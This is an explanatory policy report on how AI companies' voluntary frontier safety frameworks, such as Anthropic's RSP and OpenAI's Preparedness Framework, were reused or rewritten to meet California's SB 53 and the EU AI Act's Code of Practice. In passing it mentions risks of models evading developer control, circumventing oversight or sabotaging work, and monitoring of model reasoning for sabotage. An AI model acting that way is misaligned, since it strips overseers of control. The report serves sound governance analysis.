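# Reuse of voluntary AI safety frameworks to meet California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

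## Voluntary safety frameworks and the two laws that now require one

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models explains how it will test them for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if the tests find one. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), in force since 1 January 2026, now requires one directly, and the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, does so indirectly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all published a policy before SB 53 took effect, so each could try to meet the new requirement with text it had already written.

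Comparing a company's voluntary framework with its legal framework shows whether it promised anything different once a law required the promise. A *voluntary framework* is a policy that a developer adopts by choice. A *legal framework* is the document that a developer names as meeting SB 53 or its duties under the EU AI Act, and it can be the same document as the voluntary framework.

### What a voluntary framework contains

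METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, covers twelve published policies. Most share the same structure. The company lists the categories of risk it tracks and describes one or more capability thresholds for each, meaning things a model would have to be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. The safeguards attached to each threshold are tighter security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run) and limits on what the released model will do for users. The company also sets a process for deciding who reviews the test results and who may approve a release.

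The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF), which METR quotes, includes a category for biological and chemical threats. A model reaches the "High" threshold in that category if it can meaningfully help novices, people with only a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must have appropriate security controls in place during development, and it will not deploy the model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI derives the thresholds from threat models that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves.

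OpenAI itself judges what counts as "meaningful" help and when a risk is "sufficiently" small. Anthropic's nearest counterpart at the time, the CBRN-3 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), concerned people with roughly the same training as OpenAI's did, but its definition named no baseline year. Two thresholds that sound alike can therefore be reached at different points.

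Not every policy has all of these elements. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve described how the company would update the policy, so none of the companies presented its policy as fixed.

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September of that year. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework (PF) and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to evaluate their models for severe risks and mitigate any they found. Only those three of the sixteen had already released a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024),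 the first edition of the survey. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA were among the companies that had published policies. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, so they did not legally require signatories to publish anything.

### SB 53: a duty to publish a framework and to follow it

California's legislators openly built on this practice. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), they credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice. They added that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting should be mandatory.

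SB 53 followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability and undergo annual third-party audits. SB 53 was narrower from the start, and legislators cut it further. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 2025 hearing. The committee's staff called the result "very light-touch" and noted that it requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but prescribes no particular standards.

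SB 53 requires a safety framework from any "large frontier developer", a company that meets two conditions. First, it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Second, it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that meets only the computing condition has lighter duties, such as a basic report on each new model.

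The framework must address *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The enacted text requires both the harm and one of these kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists them as if any one were enough. Large-scale political manipulation, which some voluntary frameworks track, therefore falls outside the definition unless it also fits one of the three.

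A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. In it the company has to describe its approach to ten topics:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
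4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides to deploy a model or to use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and judging when a modified model needs fresh disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights against tampering and theft;
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. internal governance that ensures the company carries all this out;
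10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

A company must describe its approach to each topic in the list. Under the second topic, for example, it must explain its thresholds but can decide where to set them. It may redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

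Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes this as a duty to update every year, but the statute allows a company to leave its framework unchanged after a review. If the company makes a material modification, it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The legislature did not define "material" and set no standard for the justification. The 30 days appear to run from the modification itself, so a company may change its framework and tell the public up to 30 days later.

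SB 53 also prohibits two kinds of materially false or misleading statements. No frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, and a large frontier developer may not make one about its implementation of, or compliance with, its own framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The second prohibition will mostly apply to documents other than the framework. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, and the summary is where it is most likely to claim that it followed its own rules.

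A company that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company the duty covers, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The statute does not specify whether a court would count violations by model, by day, or by broken clause. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The act also protects employees who report violations.

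### The EU duty and the Code of Practice

The EU imposes the duty to have a framework indirectly, starting with a class of models that pose *systemic risk*, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The main test for this class, according to the European Commission's official page *Article 51*, is the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model belongs to the class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission can also designate models itself, and there is no revenue condition.

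Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article does not require the provider to write a framework.

That comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Following the Code is optional, and the binding duties remain those of the Act. Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. Only harmonised standards give providers the stronger benefit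 of a legal presumption of conformity.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, opens with a commitment to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". Its drafters expected only some 5 to 15 providers to fall under these obligations, and warned that the computing threshold alone might soon capture hundreds of models. The content rules go well beyond California's list of topics. Signatories have to cover four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each they define risk tiers, which do the work of capability thresholds. The tiers must refer to what a model can do, must be measurable, and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The framework also has to contain:

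- a justification of why these tiers keep risk acceptable, and a high-level account of the safeguards each tier requires;
- an estimate of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far;
- an account of whether outside actors, including governments, influence the decision to proceed;
- an allocation of responsibility for risk within the company, and a process for updating the framework.

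A signatory proceeds with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory still sets the risk tiers and makes that determination itself, but it has to defend both to a regulator.

The regulator is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Signatories give it unredacted access to the framework, and to every update, within five business days of internal approval. Each update includes a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. Each signatory also assesses whether its framework is still adequate, and records any failure to follow it, at least every 12 months after a model reaches the market and sooner if there are grounds for doubt.

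Signatories have to publish a summarised version of the framework, with sensitive material removed, only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They don't have to publish even that if all their models count as similarly safe as, or safer than, models already judged acceptable. In the EU, a company can therefore show its full framework only to the AI Office, whereas in California it publishes the framework itself, apart from any redactions.

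One document can serve both laws. METR (2025) drafted an example framework that marks which passages come from the EU's Code of Practice, which from SB 53, and which from neither.

### How unchanged words gain legal force

Suppose a developer's policy contains OpenAI's rule against deploying a High model until the developer has sufficiently minimized the risk, and the developer then deploys one with no safeguards. If the policy is purely voluntary, the developer has broken a public promise and will have to answer to critics, customers and perhaps its own staff. If the developer has named the same policy, word for word, as its framework under SB 53, the release is also a failure to comply with its own framework, for which the Attorney General can seek a penalty. If the developer also wrote in its report on the model that it had followed the framework, that statement may be a separate violation.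 Singer and Phillips-Robins similarly describe the law as leaving the standards and methods to the company and then holding the company to what it wrote.

In this example, the vagueness of the promise protects the company more than the good-faith exemption does. The exemption applies to the ban on false statements, and the penalty clause contains no such exemption for a company that fails to follow its framework. But to show that a developer had not "sufficiently" minimized a risk, the Attorney General would have to dispute a judgement that the text leaves to the developer. Making a commitment legally binding therefore adds much more if the commitment is precise.

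In the EU, a framework's legal force is less direct. A signatory that ignores its framework breaks its commitment under the Code to implement it, which weakens the evidence it chose to rely on for compliance with Article 55. The Commission has been able to enforce that article since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm CMS puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

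In both California and the EU, a company still writes its own framework and can revise it. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from raising a threshold so that fewer models cross it, or from softening what follows when one does, and no official has to approve the change. The developer must publish the new text and a reason, and must then comply with the weaker version. The penalty may encourage such changes, since a company that pays for breaking its own promises has a motive to make fewer of them or phrase them loosely. However, the framework must still address all ten topics, and publishing a weaker one with a thin justification invites criticism. The Code is stricter, because a signatory's tiers must remain measurable, its framework must be at least state of the art, and the AI Office sees the changelog.

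### A test for substantive change

A company can therefore rewrite every page of its voluntary framework for legal use without committing to anything new, or reuse the text word for word and still face new liability. Checking whether each passage's threshold, triggered action, decision-maker, room for discretion or legal consequence changed is more useful than counting changed words. The table shows this check for OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical threats, using invented edits.

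| Question | The rule as it stood | An edit that would count as a change |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Meaningful help to novices, against the tools of 2021 | The company measures the help against the tools of the current year |
| Triggered action | No deployment until OpenAI has minimized the risk | Deployment goes ahead with extra monitoring |
| Decision-maker | The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models | A product executive approves them |
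| Room for discretion | The company must "sufficiently" minimize the risk | The company will do so "where practicable" |
| Legal consequence | None specific to the policy while it is voluntary | The company names the policy as its SB 53 framework and leaves the text alone |

A *substantive commitment* is text that sets a threshold, the action it triggers, who decides, or a deadline. *Relabeling* means presenting an existing policy under a new name or legal heading without changing those commitments. A relabeled policy may still have new legal consequences, so its legal effect is a separate question from whether its commitments changed. A single revision can also strengthen a policy in one way and weaken it in another, as when a company names a responsible officer for the first time but changes "will" to "may" in the same sentence.

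Replacing "severe harm" with "catastrophic risk" throughout a framework changes its threshold if the company also adopts SB 53's definition of the new phrase, even though the edit looks minor. A passage that used to cover any severe harm then covers only incidents that involve one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists and cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. New sections can be long and still commit the company to nothing new. For example, a page on incident response might only repeat the statutory deadline of 15 days for reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services, which binds the company anyway. The page would add a commitment if it named who must decide within two days whether an event counts as an incident.

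## 2025: how much of the legal requirements the voluntary frameworks already met

How much a company had to add to comply with the two laws depended on what its voluntary framework already contained. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them during that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). California's legislators therefore had a good deal of company text available when they drafted SB 53, and they drew on it.

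### A statute modelled on company documents

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, reproduces the bill with a draft finding that AI developers had "already voluntarily committed" to creating safety protocols and releasing risk assessment results. The 8 July version of the bill covered testing procedures and mitigations but did not mention capability thresholds. A requirement to describe these thresholds was added at this stage, and staff took it from company documents. They cited two system cards or model cards, which companies publish with a new model to report its abilities and test results. In one, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning mark for help with cyberattacks. In the other, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help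 with known biological threats. Staff called such thresholds "ubiquitous", and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add the requirement.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, similarly said that under the bill companies would be "defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to publish and follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

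Between July and September, the bill became easier for companies to satisfy with text they already had. The table compares the July version, including the committee's amendments, with the September version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised before the final votes.

| Matter | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | The developer describes each topic "in specific detail" | The developer describes how it "approaches" each topic |
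| Response to a threshold | It lists the actions it will take at each threshold | It describes how it applies mitigations on the basis of its assessments |
| A model reaches a threshold for the first time | It reports this to the Attorney General as a critical safety incident | No incident report |
| Repeatability | It says how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments | No such topic |
| Clarity | From 2030, an outside auditor judges whether the document is clear enough to assess the developer's practices | No audit |

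The required level of detail probably matters most for reuse. Suppose a company's policy said only that it would take "appropriate" measures once a model crossed a threshold. The company would have had to write something new under the July wording, but under the September wording it can present the same sentence as its approach, and no auditor will check whether that sentence has any substance.

The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations that thanked legislators for changing the required level of detail. The three groups still opposed the bill unless it was amended, but mostly over matters outside the framework itself. They objected to the revenue threshold, regular reports on internal use, new whistleblower rules, and a $1 million penalty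 that they feared could punish a paperwork error. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

Under the September text, companies could also reuse a system card as the transparency report that must accompany a new model. The Governor of California (2025), announcing the signature on 29 September, summarised the framework duty as describing how a company has incorporated national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The legislature's findings called published frameworks an industry best practice, so a company could cite its existing policy as part of that description.

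Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release issued the week after the legislature passed SB 53, that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". The bill's co-sponsor Encode AI used almost the same phrase. Supporters had a reason to make the bill sound modest after the governor vetoed SB 1047, but the drafting history supports their description, since legislators expected companies to reuse their policies.

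### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, writing that its requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It gave its RSP and system cards as examples and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. Its main argument for a law was that developers could face growing competitive incentives to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programs as models became more powerful, and that a legal duty would keep disclosure from becoming optional.

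Anthropic also wrote that all covered models would now be "legally held to this standard". This overstates the bill. SB 53 requires each company to follow its own framework, so a company whose framework is weaker than the RSP has less to comply with. In the same endorsement, Anthropic asked that later rules require more detail about tests, evaluations and mitigations. The company apparently expected to meet SB 53 without much difficulty.

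A month earlier, OpenAI had asked California to consider a developer compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered into a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal agency. It made the request in Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter dated 11 August from its chief global affairs officer to Governor Newsom. The letter does not name SB 53, but it describes the Code as already creating requirements similar to many that California was considering.

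OpenAI was well placed to benefit because it had announced the previous week that it intended to sign the Code, and had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test its models for capabilities relevant to national security. Lehane argued that state rules should not duplicate federal and international ones, and that federal bodies can run tests a state cannot, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. He also argued that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while their Chinese competitors ignored them.

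The point about duplication is fair, because the Code demands more than SB 53 does of a framework's contents. But a signature is a much weaker test than a published framework. A signatory to the Code can share most of its framework only with the EU's AI Office, and a federal testing agreement need not involve a framework at all. If California had accepted the proposal as written, OpenAI could have complied without publishing anything that the state's Attorney General could later enforce. Legislators did not take it up. The nearest provision in the September bill lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet certain conditions, but it does not cover the EU's Code.

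### How the 2025 policies scored

Anthropic's claim that companies already followed these practices was about whether they had policies, and is little evidence of what those policies contained. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the content by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, which had rated such policies before. They published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion, so readers can check the scores.

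Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The table gives the results for the four groups of criteria, with the SB 53 topic closest to each.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best practices combined | Nearest SB 53 topic |
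|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | Internal governance |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | Mitigations and security of model weights |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | None of its own |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | Capability thresholds |

A policy with a score of 18 percent could still comply with SB 53. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. This vagueness lowers a company's score in their study, but under SB 53, a company that writes that it may consider a pause has described its approach. A high score would not prove compliance either, because the researchers did not base their criteria on California's list of topics. A company could do well on most of the criteria while omitting, for example,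 how it responds to critical safety incidents.

The scores are more informative about the Code of Practice, which regulates content more closely. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. The Code requires companies to set measurable tiers and justify them. Most companies also scored near zero on finding unidentified risks. They listed fixed categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, with no process for noticing new ones.

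On governance, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic documented a similar position in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores are weaker evidence of whether companies met the legal requirements, because the Code requires a company to allocate responsibility for risk, which it can do without appointing a dedicated risk officer.

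Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Both laws address this problem, SB 53 through a published justification and the EU AI Act through the Code's changelog. A company with a typical 2025 policy therefore had to start recording and explaining its changes, even if it kept every threshold the same.

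The study scored what companies wrote, and it warns that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. This limit matters even more once a policy becomes a legal framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a separate study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst on securing model weights. A company can score well for weight security commitments it does not keep, and nobody can detect that by comparing texts.

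### A worked example: METR's two drafts

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the point of view of a hypothetical developer, shows more concretely what a company had to write. METR based the 13 August version mainly on the Code of Practice and secondarily on its own survey of existing policies. It added SB 53 as a source in the 18 November version. An ordinary 2025 policy therefore needed additions for the EU to match the August version, and further additions for California to match the November version.

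Much of the August draft resembles policies that companies already had. Its tier for chemical and biological weapons, for instance, covers a model whose expert-level guidance significantly raises a non-expert's chance of developing, acquiring or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. A developer has to judge what "significantly" means, as with OpenAI's "meaningful" help, but METR adds a test based on comparison with existing models. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached an equivalent threshold. Any new model that performs similarly on biological benchmarks is presumed to reach the tier too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, indicates otherwise.

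Before developing a model that will reach this tier, the developer needs security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing the model, the developer must also verify the identity of users who want advanced chemical or biological capabilities, monitor use, filter inputs and outputs, and confirm that thousands of hours of adversarial testing have not produced a universal way to bypass the safeguards.

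Other parts of the August draft come from the Code and have no obvious place in the usual structure of a voluntary policy. They include the estimate of when the developer will reach higher tiers and the rules on similarly safe models. Under the draft, the developer also writes a report on each model for the regulator, allocates resources for managing risk, and promotes what the Code calls a healthy risk culture. METR could offer ready wording for cyberattacks and weapons, but its entry for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, opens with a bracketed note that a measurable tier "should be defined".

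The changes in the November draft are smaller. METR added a section on reporting risks from internal use, which corresponds to a duty in SB 53. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The August draft already had safeguards for internal use, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage, so only the reporting would be new for a developer that followed that draft. METR also added a section for a changelog, which helps meet both the Code and California's rule on justifying modifications.

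A few wording changes reduce the developer's discretion. Under the August summary, the developer would publish summaries of its framework and model reports "as necessary", a condition the November summary drops. In the August summary, independent outside assessment "may inform" decisions. In the November summary, the developer commits to giving outside evaluators access to its most capable model versions, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Not all of these changes are due to SB 53, since METR was also refining its reading of the Code.

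In the key to the November draft, METR separates the Code's specific rules on framework content from the general description of risk assessment and mitigation that the Code also requires. A developer can't safely delete the passages that METR marks as derived from neither the Code nor SB 53. They include example methods for carrying out the Code's measures, and best practices that METR added because the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a company writing only for California could leave out considerably more.

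Copying a tier from one legal setting to another can also leave a gap. The August tier for weapons starts above 100 deaths, which was also the figure in California's bill until the committee lowered it to 50 in July. The tier excludes radiological weapons because METR expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to obtain. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of weapon and also counts serious injuries. A developer that reused the August tier unchanged would therefore have no threshold for some models that could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. METR warns that the November draft may not be fully compliant, and does not believe that it is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

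### Topics covered, and topics covered thinly or not at all

Taken together, METR's survey, its drafts and the SaferAI scores suggest that most 2025 policies already covered:

- capability thresholds, chiefly for weapons and cyberattacks;
- safeguards attached to those thresholds, although companies often promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them;
- security for model weights, at least on paper;
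- a process for updating the policy.

They covered these topics thinly, or in many cases not at all:

- how much risk the company accepts, and why its thresholds keep risk below that level;
- safeguards against loss of control, where companies mostly described open research;
- a process for finding risks outside the listed categories;
- who makes the final decision, and who inside the company can check it;
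- reasons for changes to the policy.

Some tasks were new to every company because the laws created them:

- regular summaries of internal-use risk for California's Office of Emergency Services;
- reports of critical safety incidents to the same office under a statutory deadline;
- unredacted access to the framework for the EU's AI Office, with a changelog for each update.

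## December 2025 to February 2026: Anthropic separates its legal framework from its voluntary one

Anthropic's RSP scored highest of the twelve policies in the SaferAI study, and the company had cited it when endorsing SB 53. Anthropic still wrote a second document to comply with the law, though the simplest way would have been to add the missing topics to the RSP and name it as the legal framework. It announced this document, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Two months later it rewrote the RSP and dropped the policy's best-known promise, to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Whether SB 53 could have held the company to that promise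 depends largely on whether the FCF contained it.

### What Anthropic announced

The FCF describes how Anthropic assesses and mitigates risks from cyber offence, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It sets out tiers for evaluating a model's capabilities in each of these categories. It also covers the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. These details come from Anthropic's announcement, which summarises the FCF without quoting its tiers or safeguards, so it doesn't show how strict the FCF is.

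The risk categories closely follow the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The other four subjects Anthropic mentioned (tiers, mitigations, weight security and incident response) are all on the statute's list of ten topics. The FCF must also address the remaining six, including internal governance, the use of third parties and risks from internal use, although the announcement doesn't discuss them.

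Anthropic wrote that much of the FCF "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years", citing its RSP and system cards as examples. The FCF would be its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", which it did not name. The RSP would remain voluntary and set out what Anthropic believed best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

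When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, it listed penalties for noncompliance among the bill's requirements and gave the RSP as its example of existing practice. By December, it had a separate legal framework that covered overlapping risks. California's Attorney General could seek a penalty if Anthropic violated that framework, but not if it violated the RSP.

### What the RSP promised at the time

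Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company announced the FCF. Anthropic presented it as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and the policy set out a procedure for meeting that commitment.

Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, meaning that either its "effective compute" had increased fourfold or six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Effective compute expresses better performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. If either condition applied, staff tested the model with its safety training removed, since an attacker might bypass that training. They then wrote a report arguing that the model was far enough below each capability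 threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the argument succeeded. If it did not, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even without proof that it had.

Crossing a threshold triggered a stronger set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The ASL-3 deployment standard required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the ASL-3 security standard required protecting model weights from most attackers other than states. If Anthropic could not meet these standards immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If that was also impossible, it would replace a deployed model with a less capable one, or delete the weights of a model it could not secure. It would also pause training any model at least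 as capable until it met the ASL-3 security standard.

These are substantive commitments that set a threshold, specify an action and name the people who decide. But Anthropic included an exception in a footnote. If another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The exception had broadened over time. The 2023 version allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing about an imminent global catastrophe, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the research blog of the AI governance institute GovAI.

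The pledge was also less precise for future models than for existing ones. Anthropic already had its ASL-3 protections in place by February 2026, so a pause was more likely to involve the safeguards for more dangerous models. For those models, the RSP referred to an ASL-4 standard that Anthropic had not yet defined. Anthropic had promised only to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, so it would have written the standard that determined whether it had to pause.

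### The FCF and RSP 2.2 compared

The table sets the RSP's thresholds beside the categories that Anthropic announced for the FCF.

| Risk | RSP 2.2 | FCF, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | CBRN-3: significant help to people with a basic technical background. CBRN-4: substantial help to moderately resourced state programs | Has tiers |
| Cyber offence | No threshold, only "ongoing assessment" | Has tiers |
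| Sabotage and loss of control | No separate threshold, but a required argument about misaligned models at AI R&D-4 | Has tiers |
| Automated AI research | AI R&D-4: full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's job at Anthropic. AI R&D-5: dramatic acceleration of AI progress | Not on the list |

The FCF and the RSP both cover CBRN weapons, and the FCF may repeat the RSP's thresholds. The RSP's short definition of CBRN-3 names no baseline year, but an appendix compares an attacker who has full access to the model with one who has the online resources of 2023. The appendix assumes that the attacker has funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. If the FCF repeated the definition without the appendix, Anthropic could compare a model with today's tools instead, which would make the same model look less dangerous.

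The FCF most clearly adds to the RSP on cyber offence. In the RSP, Anthropic promised to consult experts, test models before or after deployment and consider limits on access, but it postponed any decision about thresholds. A tier for cyber offence in the FCF would be a new substantive commitment if it triggers a specific safeguard. It would also have been predictable, because both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice cover cyberattacks. The RSP's thresholds for automated AI research have no counterpart in SB 53's definition, and Anthropic's description of the FCF doesn't include them.

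Of the remaining parts of the test for substantive change, only the legal consequence is clear. On the *triggered action*, Anthropic mentions an "approach to mitigations", which is close to SB 53's own undemanding wording. The statute also requires a description of internal governance, but the announcement names no officer or board as the *decision-maker*. The announcement also omits the wording that would determine the *room for discretion*, such as any exception in the FCF for reckless competitors. As for the *legal consequence*, only a breach of the FCF counts as a failure to comply with the legal framework.

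Anthropic's announcement mentions none of the following promises from RSP 2.2:

- to pause training when security for an equally capable model falls short;
- to withdraw a model or delete its weights if no adequate interim measure exists;
- to write an "affirmative case", at AI R&D-4, explaining how the company has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels;
- to share a decision to deploy with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, before going ahead;
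- to notify the US government when a model needs more than the basic ASL-2 safeguards;
- to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures;
- to publish any change to the policy before it takes effect.

Some of these may appear in the FCF in another form, since SB 53 requires it to address governance, third-party assessment and updates. None of the ten topics requires a company to pause training, delete weights or notify a federal agency. Anthropic had no legal reason to copy those promises into the FCF, and doing so would have exposed the company to penalties for breaking them.

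### RSP 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Its opening line describes it as the company's "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. It no longer includes the earlier promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, as saying that the biggest change in the new version is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

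Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones, for models that can help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. It lists the more demanding measures as industry recommendations and does not commit to following them alone. These include security at roughly Level 4 on a scale by the research organisation RAND, which would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers.

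The table compares version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and keeps the structure of version 3.0.

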